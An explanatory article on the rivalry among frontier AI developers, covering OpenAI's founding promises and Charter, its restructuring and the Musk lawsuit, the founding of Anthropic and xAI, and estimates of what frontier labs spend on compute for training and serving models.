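# Competition among frontier AI developers: capital, rivalry and cooperation

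## The frontier developers and the mission they shared

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The few such companies are nearly all American or Chinese, and they compete for investors' money, computer chips, researchers and customers. Several started out with a different ambition, promising to develop AI for everyone's benefit. Their founders thought it might become the most consequential technology ever built and feared what it could do if handled carelessly. How these companies compete matters to people outside the industry largely because of the racing dynamic, in which each developer speeds up or takes more risk because it expects its competitors to do so.

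### The companies

OpenAI, based in San Francisco, makes ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought this kind of AI to a mass audience in late 2022. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory and is now a company controlled by a non-profit. Sam Altman, one of its founders, runs it.

Former OpenAI employees, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. The company makes the Claude models. In BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), Reuters reporters suggested that the boom in generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) might have come later without the rivalry between the two companies.

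Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory and makes the Gemini models. Google bought DeepMind, a London start-up, in 2014 and merged it with its other main AI research group in 2023. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, Google DeepMind has a very profitable parent company.

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, became known in AI for Llama, a family of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

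xAI makes the Grok models. Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI, launched it in July 2023 with staff from Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and his own car company Tesla, as Fortune (2023) reported. Since February 2026 it has been part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company.

The leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund; the e-commerce group Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models; and the start-up Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi. They have released many of their best models with open weights.

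### Training, running and compute

A modern AI model is a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets their values. The computer feeds the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word). The computer then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the right word more likely, and repeats this process over trillions of words. In later rounds of training, developers reward the model for helpful answers, working code or correct solutions.

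Running the model doesn't change its parameters. The model takes in a question and produces its answer piece by piece. Developers pay a large sum for training before the first sale, while the cost of running a model grows with the number of customers and how long the model works on each problem. Both training and running a model use compute, the computing power that developers usually buy or rent as specialized chips in data centers.

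More compute allows developers to train a model with more parameters on more text. In 2020 a group of researchers, most of them at OpenAI and several of them later founders of Anthropic, measured how this affected a model's average prediction error. Provided that data and model size grew too, the error fell roughly in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is the amount of compute, so ten times the compute cut the error by about 11 percent. The pattern held over a huge range of sizes, and small reductions in error went together with abilities that people cared about, such as translating or writing programs. It is an observed regularity, and better data and algorithms have also mattered a good deal, but it gave developers a fairly dependable way to turn money into capability. OpenAI had already explained in 2019, when it announced a partnership with Microsoft, that its work "requires a lot of capital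 for computational power" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*).

The early promises date mostly from before anyone had bills of that kind.

### DeepMind's ethics board

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a system that can do almost any intellectual task a person can. Few investors took this seriously then. According to *DeepMind and Google*, a history of the company, DeepMind raised £2 million in early funding, £1.4 million of it from the technology investor Peter Thiel. Google paid $600 million for DeepMind in January 2014, which gave Thiel and the other early investors a return of 5,000 percent.

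Google also agreed to set up an ethics board. It did not confirm this when it announced the purchase, and the public learned of the board through a leak to the news site The Information, reported in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014). The promise may well have decided the sale. Jaan Tallinn, another early investor, told The Guardian in 2017 that Google's bid had not been the best in purely financial terms, and that DeepMind accepted it partly because of the promised board. He added that he had not been privy to the details of the negotiations.

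The board's later work is hard to establish. For three years DeepMind refused to tell The Guardian who sat on it or what it discussed. Hassabis did say in January 2016 that the board had met, that its main purpose so far was to educate its own members, and that nothing had happened that warranted an announcement. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had made the case for worrying about superintelligent AI, defended the board's silence, saying that a board concerned with long-term questions should do its work well rather than quickly. That is a fair answer to complaints that the board was slow, but it hardly explains why its members' names had to be secret. The members of DeepMind's separate board for its health projects were publicly named, unpaid and free to speak about what they saw.

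Google's agreement to let the US Department of War use its models renewed questions about the terms of the sale. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a commentary, describes the permitted uses as almost unlimited and as including autonomous weapons, and treats the agreement as a breach of the condition on which Hassabis sold the company. That may be right, but because DeepMind had stayed silent about the board, outsiders had very little against which to judge Google's conduct.

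### OpenAI's promise to share

OpenAI announced itself on December 11, 2015 as a non-profit research company "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). The founders argued that nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive, and that when it did, the world would need a leading institution that could put a good outcome for all ahead of its own interest. Altman, Musk, Thiel, the investor Reid Hoffman, Amazon Web Services and several others had together committed $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" over the next few years.

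The announcement also contained the promises about openness that people still remember. OpenAI said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code, would share its patents "(if any)" with the world, and would collaborate freely with other institutions.

These commitments were weaker than their later reputation suggests. OpenAI encouraged its researchers to publish but did not oblige them to, and the founders had already considered withholding some technology. In a November 2015 email that OpenAI later released, Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. The press release was also slightly cautious. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reprinted it on the day, and in that version the founders hoped to see AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely." The copy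 now on OpenAI's website has only "as possible," without "safely."

### The Asilomar principle

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, brought AI researchers and company founders together at Asilomar in California. The resulting principles included one on "Race Avoidance," which Conn (2017) quotes in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner cutting on safety standards." Conn explains that the principle was needed because the first team to make a breakthrough gains money, prestige and market power, so every team has a reason to hurry.

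The principle does not address that reason. It contains no safety standard, no way to tell whether a team has cut corners, and no penalty for a team that does. By then the industry had its own cooperative body, the Partnership on AI, whose first five members were DeepMind, Facebook, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft, but The Guardian observed that same month that it had not yet done much.

### The Charter and its assist clause

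In its 2018 Charter, which set out the principles it would follow in pursuing its mission, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and committed to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. It said it would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve this.

In its assist clause, OpenAI wrote that it was worried about late-stage AGI development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety ..." It said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would be worked out in case-by-case agreements, but OpenAI said a typical trigger would be a "better-than-even chance" that the other project would succeed within two years.

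The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, since a leader with a competitor close behind has a reason to skip precautions, and that reason disappears if the competitor gives up the chase. But nearly every term in the clause leaves the decision to OpenAI. It would have to judge whether the other project's values were good enough and estimate the project's chances, presumably without seeing much of its unpublished work. The two-year trigger is only "typical," and assistance could mean anything from handing over chips and staff to sharing some safety research.

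The clause also works best when one project is clearly ahead. If two developers each think they are about 18 months from AGI, each can sincerely believe that the other has not come close "before we do," and neither steps aside. The pressure to cut corners is probably worst in this case. Elsewhere in the Charter, OpenAI committed itself to staying "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities," arguing that advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. A company that succeeds in this will seldom see another project clearly ahead of it.

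OpenAI nevertheless treated the clause as a real safeguard. *Planning for AGI and beyond* cites it, together with a cap on shareholders' returns, as part of a structure meant to align OpenAI's incentives with a good outcome.

Documents differ on whether the promise still stands in 2026. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it signed an agreement with the California Attorney General, *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), under which the new company "will publish" the Charter. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had fought to keep the non-profit in charge, lists the commitment to stop and assist among what survived the restructuring. In June 2026 the Charter was still on OpenAI's website with the clause intact.

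In April 2026, however, Altman (2026) set out five principles for the company in *Our principles*, and the assist clause is not among them. The closest statement is an expectation that OpenAI will at times need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it proceeds. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, concluded that OpenAI will no longer step aside for a safer competitor, which slightly overstates the change because Altman did not withdraw the Charter. But in its June 2026 public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) described its work as guided by the five new principles. Most likely, the clause formally remains in force but OpenAI no longer plans around it.

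### How far the founders agreed

The frontier developers had people and funders in common. Thiel, for example, backed both DeepMind and OpenAI. Together, these documents give the impression of a single community with a common purpose, though the private record is less harmonious.

On May 25, 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first." He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" with many of the 50 or so best people in the field, structured so that the technology would belong to the world. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which compiles messages from the two men's later lawsuit and OpenAI's own releases.

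Hassabis had much the same plan, with a different team in mind. A *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's book about DeepMind, describes his hope of managing the risks by gathering the best developers into one group, which people also compared to the Manhattan Project. Musk and Hoffman attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX. By Mallaby's account, they came as invited guests, learned DeepMind's plans, and then double-crossed Hassabis by backing OpenAI. That is Hassabis's view of the quarrel, and Musk and Hoffman might well describe it differently. Even so, a board meant to provide oversight seems to have helped create a competitor.

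So the founders agreed about the stakes, and largely about the goal, but they did not trust one another to reach it. This encourages racing, because someone who believes that the future depends on who builds AGI first, and who trusts his own group more than the others, has a moral reason to hurry as well as a commercial one. The assist clause was an attempt to deal with this, but it applies only to a project that OpenAI considers "value-aligned," and the founders disagreed about which groups could be trusted. In 2018 Google was an obvious candidate to build AGI first, and Altman had proposed OpenAI because he wanted someone other than Google to do it.

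OpenAI's founders soon came to distrust one another too. Musk left the board in 2018 after his offer to lead the organization was refused, and when he launched xAI five years later, he called it "definitely in competition" with OpenAI, according to Fortune.

OpenAI settled on a more modest idea of cooperation than the one in its Charter. In a 2019 post on safety, OpenAI argued that developers could cooperate while still competing, as long as they took proper precautions. On November 30, 2026, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared safety standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They also praised commercial competition, which they said "drives progress, gives people choice, and helps prevent a concentration of power."

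## How one mission produced rival companies

OpenAI's founders began arguing about money in 2017 and, within weeks, about control. Much of the evidence comes from emails and text messages that OpenAI published in 2024, while Musk was suing it. OpenAI chose them to show that Musk had also wanted a for-profit company. They are good evidence of what people wrote at the time, but OpenAI's summaries sometimes go beyond what the messages show.

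### The cost of keeping up with Google

In 2017 OpenAI was training a system to play the video game Dota 2 and found that it needed far more compute than expected. Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who led its research, explained the problem to Musk in June. A laboratory with thousands of chips had long been able to run many experiments at once, but it couldn't run a single large experiment much faster than anyone else, so a university group could keep pace with Google. Researchers had now learned to spread one experiment over hundreds of chips. Sutskever attributed 95 percent of progress to running big experiments quickly, and estimated that the smallest cluster of machines needed to compete had become 10 to 100 times larger.

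OpenAI had 600 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation in training), and his immediate request was for 5,000. They would cost at most $12 million to buy and another $5 million to $6 million to run for a year. He expected hardware spending to grow exponentially each year, but believed that less than $10 billion of hardware would ultimately be enough to build AGI. He estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's two AI groups, already had about 100,000 GPUs.

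OpenAI's founders announced commitments of $1 billion in 2015, but the non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors, according to an OpenAI post that Fortune (2024) reported.

A for-profit company was the obvious remedy, and Musk had suggested one before OpenAI launched. He wrote to Altman in November 2015 that an ordinary corporation with a parallel non-profit would probably be better. In July 2017 Brockman noted after a meeting that he and Sutskever agreed with Musk that the non-profit had been right early on but might no longer be. A week later Brockman proposed that OpenAI remain a non-profit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit making both AI and hardware from 2018, and eventually, at no set date, become a government project. When OpenAI's system beat the world's best players at one-on-one Dota that August, Musk said it was time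 for the next step.

### Who would control it

Musk wanted to be chief executive and to own most of the shares. Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between, reported that he seemed fairly immovable on a stake of 50 to 60 percent. OpenAI summarizes this as a demand for "absolute control." Musk's email is more ambiguous. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company," but that this would change quickly, and he described a board that might grow to 16 people, on which he would have a quarter of the influence. During the negotiations, his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation to serve as the new OpenAI. This is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns.

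On September 20 Brockman and Sutskever backed out. They told Musk that the structure gave him a path to permanent control of AGI, whatever he now intended. They wrote that they shared his fear that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship" at DeepMind, so it was a bad idea to let Musk become a dictator instead. In the same email they said they couldn't fully trust Altman's judgment and didn't understand why he wanted the title of chief executive so much. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* highlights their question to Altman: "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They also admitted that the prospect of financial returns in two or three years had kept them from objecting sooner.

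Musk answered nine minutes later that he would give no more money until the others made a firm commitment to stay. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit.

The argument about money resumed in January 2018, when Musk wrote that OpenAI was on course for "certain failure relative to Google." OpenAI says he proposed to fold it into Tesla, with an immediate budget of a billion dollars. Brockman still hoped OpenAI would remain a non-profit, because he considered the "moral high ground" its biggest tool, and he warned against a last-minute race: "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." But after talking to possible backers, he also reported that some were willing to donate and that there was a "very large appetite" to invest.

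Musk left the board the next month. He publicly cited a possible conflict of interest with Tesla's AI work. The conflict was real but looks secondary, since the founders had spent the previous autumn fighting over control. In December 2018 he put OpenAI's chance of staying relevant at zero without a dramatic change. He added that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it."

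### The capped-profit company

OpenAI responded in March 2019 by creating OpenAI LP, a company that could take investors' money but that the non-profit's board still controlled. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a fixed multiple, and everything beyond that would go to the non-profit. For the first investors the multiple was 100, so someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. According to a 2022 message that OpenAI published, the board could also cancel all equity if safety required it.

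OpenAI's founders thought that AGI might produce wealth on a scale no company had seen, and the cap of 100 times the investment was for that case. It makes no difference to an ordinary successful company. Musk's only comment on the draft announcement was to ask OpenAI to make clear that he had no financial interest in the for-profit arm. OpenAI says it offered him equity several times and he declined.

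Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and became OpenAI's main supplier of computing power. Until then OpenAI had rented it from Google, the company it was founded to beat. Altman had told Musk in December 2018 that he was working on a deal to switch OpenAI to Microsoft.

### The founding of Anthropic

Dario Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016, became its vice president of research and helped build GPT-2 and GPT-3, early versions of the models behind ChatGPT. He left in late 2020 with several colleagues, and they started Anthropic in 2021. Fortune (2026) attributes their departure to disagreements about safety, commercialization and Altman's leadership style.

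OpenAI announced in December 2020 that the group was planning a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research, and said it supported the move. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei denied having left over the Microsoft deal, or over commercialization as such, since he had helped to commercialize GPT-3 himself. He objected to how OpenAI went about it, and said it was more productive to leave with people you trust than to keep arguing with someone else's vision.

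eWeek's *Inside the AI Breakup That Turned Into a $300 Billion Rivalry* gives a less polite account, summarizing a Wall Street Journal investigation by Keach Hagey, who interviewed current and former employees of both companies. In that account, a disagreement about principles turned into a personal falling-out. Everyone involved now has a company to defend or a grievance, so it is hard to say how much each cause mattered in 2020. Safety and trust seem to have mattered more than money, because Amodei's group could have had Microsoft's money by staying and had to find its own investors after leaving. Anthropic is also a for-profit public benefit corporation.

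### ChatGPT and Google's response

By mid-2022 both companies had the technology to build a chatbot. Anthropic says it had trained a first version of Claude and was holding it back to do safety research. OpenAI was considering releasing an assistant alongside its next model, GPT-4, in March 2023.

According to a June 2026 Reuters feature on the feud between Altman and Amodei, republished by Daily Sabah, rumors of Anthropic's project reached Altman in mid-November 2022. He told staff to get a chatbot ready as fast as they could. OpenAI released ChatGPT about two weeks later, on November 30, and Anthropic released Claude a few months after that.

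The release dates are public, and Anthropic has acknowledged holding Claude back. The rumor, Altman's order and the March plan all rest on four people whom Reuters did not name, speaking more than three years later. If they are right, rivalry brought the chatbot forward by about four months. That is much less than the feature's opening suggests, which credits the rivalry with the speed of the whole boom. Still, a rumor about a product that Anthropic had delayed for safety was enough to make OpenAI hurry, because OpenAI couldn't count on the delay to last.

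Google had the most to lose, since people might ask a chatbot their questions instead of using a search engine. The New York Times reported in December 2022 that Google's management had declared a "code red." Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. Its parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a single day after Bard made a factual error in an advertisement.

In April Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind under Hassabis. The two groups had competed for years inside one company. In 2017 Sutskever had passed on a story that Google Brain's experiments used up DeepMind's share of the computers. DeepMind's leaders had tried for years to negotiate more independence from Google, without success. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said that combining the groups would significantly accelerate progress. Google merged them to catch up with its rivals. A shortage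 of capital had little to do with it, since both groups already had a rich owner.

### xAI and the 2023 board crisis

When Musk left OpenAI, he said he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla, the only company he thought could raise enough money. Five years later he instead set up xAI, a new company that gave him the control his OpenAI co-founders had refused him in 2017. OpenAI dates xAI's start to March 2023, four months before Musk introduced it publicly.

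On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The non-profit's directors had the legal right to do this, and their power over the company was supposed to be the main safeguard of the capped-profit structure. But nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. The company was worth little without its staff and Microsoft's computers, and Altman was back within five days. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had voted to remove him, lost their board seats.

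Competition with Anthropic was part of the background to the crisis. The New York Times reported that Altman had reproached Toner for co-writing a paper that compared OpenAI's caution unfavorably with Anthropic's. During the crisis, OpenAI's directors spoke to Amodei about merging the two companies under his leadership. A former OpenAI executive confirmed this in a deposition, adding that they considered it only "extremely briefly." Three unnamed people told Reuters that news of the idea infuriated many OpenAI employees and that the anger lasted.

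The feud has since become public. In February 2026 Altman called Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements "deceptive." The same month, at a summit in India, Prime Minister Narendra Modi encouraged the executives on stage to join hands, and a video shows Altman and Amodei, side by side, declining to do so. The companies also respond to each other's products, as ordinary competitors might well do without any personal dislike. According to three of Reuters's unnamed sources, Amodei moved researchers to reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) around late 2024, after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. OpenAI put more resources into its coding product after Anthropic released a powerful update to its own in late 2025.

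### The end of the profit cap

In late 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the non-profit's control of the business. It dropped the change of control in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. A recapitalization completed in October 2025 turned the business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, with ordinary shares and no cap on returns. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26 percent and kept the power to appoint the company's board. Microsoft held about 27 percent.

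Whether the non-profit gained or lost from the recapitalization depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose, to simplify, that the capped claims totaled C and that OpenAI eventually pays out V. Under the old arrangement, the non-profit would receive V − C, or nothing if V is less than C. Under the new one, it receives 0.26V. The two are equal when V is about 1.35 times C. Below that, the non-profit is better off with its shares. Far above it, the non-profit would have received most of the money under the old cap. The founders had designed the cap for that extreme outcome. In the recapitalization, the non-profit gave up a large claim on it in exchange for a good stake in more likely outcomes. This calculation ignores dilution by later investors and some extra shares that the foundation can earn if the company's value grows enormously.

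Musk tried to stop the conversion in court, but the judge refused to block it. According to OpenAI's filing in his lawsuit (OpenAI, 2026), Musk argued that the company might never obtain proper approval from the two attorneys general.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024 and moved to federal court that August. In its *Notice of Motion and Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), OpenAI asked the judge to reject four claims without a trial: breach of charitable trust, constructive fraud, fraud and unjust enrichment. The first mattered most for the original mission. A charity that receives money for a specific purpose may have a legal duty to use it for that purpose. Musk said he gave on the condition that OpenAI be open source and remain a non-profit. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found the evidence unclear but let the claim go to trial, according to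 Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

Musk had given OpenAI $38 million and sought between $79 billion and $134 billion in damages from it and Microsoft, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Seeks Up to $134 Billion Damages From OpenAI, Microsoft* (2026). He later asked that any damages go to OpenAI's charitable arm and that Altman leave its board.

The evidence on the mission was mixed. The Verge noted in its list of trial exhibits that Musk had largely drafted the mission and had stressed the importance of a non-profit. But he had also preferred an ordinary corporation in 2015 and registered a for-profit in 2017. These facts are easier to reconcile than either side's lawyers allowed, because Musk may well have wanted a non-profit at first and later a for-profit under his own control. That would make him inconsistent, but it wouldn't settle whether his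 donations came with conditions. OpenAI's lawyers maintained that they came with none, and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind.

Altman and OpenAI denied promising that it would stay a non-profit forever. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that the founders didn't think any one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are." Brockman revealed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, which Musk's side could cite as proof of enrichment. Musk told the jury that "it's not OK to steal a charity," while OpenAI said his motive was to help xAI.

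The quarrel was also personal. According to The Ringer (2026), Musk approached the founders about a settlement two days before the trial and, when Brockman rebuffed him, promised that Brockman and Altman would be "the most hated men in America" by the end of the week.

On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring the charitable trust claim and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal. The jury found that he had known of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The jury was advisory, but the judge immediately accepted its finding and dismissed the claims.

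The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing (The Decoder, 2026). OpenAI won the case, but no court has decided whether the company broke a promise to its donors.

Musk announced an appeal, but Fortune (2026) reported that the judge suggested it would be difficult because when Musk knew enough to sue is a question of fact. In July Musk won an order that could lead the court to consider his antitrust case against OpenAI and Microsoft, though Swift and Wilts (2026), in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*, were unsure it would get far. xAI is separately appealing the dismissal of a suit that accuses OpenAI of taking its trade secrets by poaching engineers, according to MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026).

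### Capital or rivalry

OpenAI says it changed its structure because it needed capital and saw no alternative. There is considerable support for this explanation. In 2017 the founders disagreed about who should run OpenAI, but hardly at all about how much money it would need, and Musk, who later sued over its commercial turn, had named the largest figure. Brockman found investors much more interested than donors. DeepMind had sold itself to Google before any of these disputes, and Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI partly over how it did business, also built a commercial company. A laboratory that relied on donations probably could not have stayed at the frontier.

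But the need for capital doesn't explain why there are so many companies. If compute was the constraint, the founders had good reason to pool their money and stay together. Brockman and Sutskever told Musk explicitly that their chances were best if they joined forces, then turned him down because they didn't trust him with what they would build. Amodei's group left OpenAI even though it already had Microsoft's backing.

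The amount of capital needed also depended on the rivalry, since a laboratory willing to be second could have spent less. Musk demanded billions a year to keep OpenAI relevant against Google, and Sutskever's list of what OpenAI needed in 2017 began with having the best AI results every year.

The need for capital probably explains why OpenAI became a business, and distrust explains most of the splits. If Musk had won the argument in 2017, OpenAI would have become a for-profit company sooner, under his control. Even if the founders had trusted one another, it would very likely still have become one to compete with Google, but there might be no xAI and perhaps no Anthropic. Investors' enthusiasm also made the splits easier, because Musk and Amodei could both raise enough money to compete with OpenAI, which few people who fall out with their employer can do.

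## What it costs to train and run frontier models

Anthropic now spends nearly $10 billion on compute every three months. In 2017, Sutskever expected the hardware for AGI to cost about that much at most. Training any single model accounts for surprisingly little of Anthropic's compute spending.

### One training run

Developers seldom publish what a model cost to train, but outsiders can estimate the compute bill from four numbers:

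cost = operations ÷ (chip speed × utilization) × price of chip time

Operations are the additions and multiplications that chips perform during training. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or fragment of a word) in the training data. Chip speed is the manufacturer's peak rate. Utilization is the fraction of that peak the chips achieve, since they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. The price of chip time is the hourly rent for one chip or, for an owner, the average hourly cost of buying, housing and powering it over its working life.

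A hypothetical run of 5×10^26 operations could train a model with a trillion parameters on about 83 trillion tokens. If the chips have a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and the developer achieves 40 percent utilization, each chip does 4×10^14 useful operations per second. The run would take 1.25×10^12 chip-seconds, or about 347 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $694 million. With 100,000 chips, it would last just under five months.

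These assumptions are realistic for 2025. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5×10^26 operations. The assumed chip speed is roughly that of Nvidia's H100, for years the standard AI chip, using 16-bit numbers. The H100 is twice as fast with less precise 8-bit numbers, which would halve the cost if utilization stayed the same.

The price is also close to what OpenAI seems to have paid. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew from 400,000 to 1.7 million H100 equivalents during 2025, and cites media reports that the company spent $16 billion on cloud compute that year. If capacity averaged about a million chips, OpenAI paid roughly $1.80 per chip-hour. Utilization matters as much as price, and outsiders usually have to guess it. At 30 percent utilization instead of 40, the hypothetical run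 costs $926 million.

Training runs have grown since then. The largest run with an estimate trained OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and took about 9.4×10^26 operations, according to Our World in Data, which uses Epoch's database. About half of the notable models in that database have no estimate, including many of the newest, so a developer may well have done a larger run.

The cost of Astra's run depends heavily on the chips used and their price. Rental prices rose by about 30 percent in early 2026, which would take the H100 from $2 to $2.60 an hour. The newer chips in Nvidia's GB200 servers are about two and a half times as fast as the H100. Epoch AI calculates that a large cloud company pays a total of $8.5 million a year for each megawatt of these servers. At about 1.8 kilowatts per chip, that is roughly $1.80 per chip per hour. The table assumes 40 percent utilization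 throughout.

| Run | Operations | Peak speed (operations per second) | Chip-hours | Price per hour | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical run | 5×10^26 | 10^15 | 347 million | $2.00 | $694 million |
| GPT-6 Astra, rented H100s | 9.4×10^26 | 10^15 | 653 million | $2.60 | $1.7 billion |
| GPT-6 Astra, GB200s at the owner's cost | 9.4×10^26 | 2.5×10^15 | 261 million | $1.80 | $470 million |

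The real figure is probably between the last two. OpenAI rents most of its compute, so it also pays its suppliers' profit margins, but by the end of 2025 most of its computing power came from chips newer than the H100.

### The rest of the bill

Brockman testified in 2026 that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute that year. Even if Astra's training run cost $1.7 billion, it would account for only about 3.4 percent of that amount.

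A good deal of the rest goes on research. Before a developer commits months of chip time to a large run, its researchers test changes on smaller models, and most ideas don't work. Some large runs also fail or produce a model that isn't worth releasing. Developers also use existing models to write training text, known as synthetic data. Later rounds of training use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts the same problem many times and developers reward good answers. The developer pays for every attempt, including the failures, and an attempt at a long programming task can take hours.

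Running a model for customers takes about two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, a third of what training takes. The hypothetical model above would use as many operations serving customers as it did in training once it had handled about 250 trillion tokens, and reasoning models reach that point sooner because they generate more tokens per answer.

Epoch AI has broken down the spending of three developers. Two of them, MiniMax and Z.ai, are smaller Chinese companies that had to publish detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026.

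| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Compute for research and training | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | (included above) | 27% | 15% |

Research and training was the largest expense at all three companies. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on it, enough for almost six training runs of the hypothetical size.

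The Anthropic column is the least reliable, and Epoch calls its estimates for the company somewhat speculative. They rest on reports by The Information about Anthropic's own projections in December 2025. Epoch inferred the cost of serving customers from a reported gross margin of 40 percent, which implies that Anthropic spent the other 60 percent of its $4.5 billion in revenue, or $2.7 billion, on delivering the service.

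The accounts Anthropic published in October and November 2026 for its planned stock market listing suggest that Epoch was about right. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile for investors, quotes compute and infrastructure expenses of $4.4 billion for the first nine months of 2025. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that these expenses rose 382 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, which implies about $2 billion for the third quarter of 2025. If expenses were slightly higher in the fourth quarter, the year's total was close to Epoch's $6.8 billion.

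In the first nine months of 2026, compute and infrastructure accounted for $18.8 billion of Anthropic's $34.5 billion in expenses. The rest included salaries and stock awards. It also included $2 billion in non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations to charity, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

Total costs keep rising even though any given level of ability gets cheaper very quickly. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model of fixed performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the performance level. But customers mostly want the newest models, and they use them far more. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a model in which the number of tokens the world can serve grows three- to fourfold a year while demand grows about tenfold. The demand figure is rough, and the comparison comes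 from an opinion piece by two Epoch researchers, but it is consistent with the rise in chip rents.

### How fast spending has grown

In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch's Josh You puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year.

Anthropic's recent spending needs little estimation, because the company's accounts show $9.863 billion for the quarter. At that rate, a year's spending would be $39.5 billion, about 91 times the 2023 total. The middle of that quarter came a little over three years after the middle of 2023, so spending rose by a factor of slightly more than four each year, on average.

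The third quarter was unusually expensive, however. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*) and a little over $3 billion in the first, based on the first-half total in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). About half of the third-quarter bill was for compute rented at short notice. Anthropic said this "currently costs significantly more" than compute under multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Some of the growth in spending therefore came from higher prices rather than more computing.

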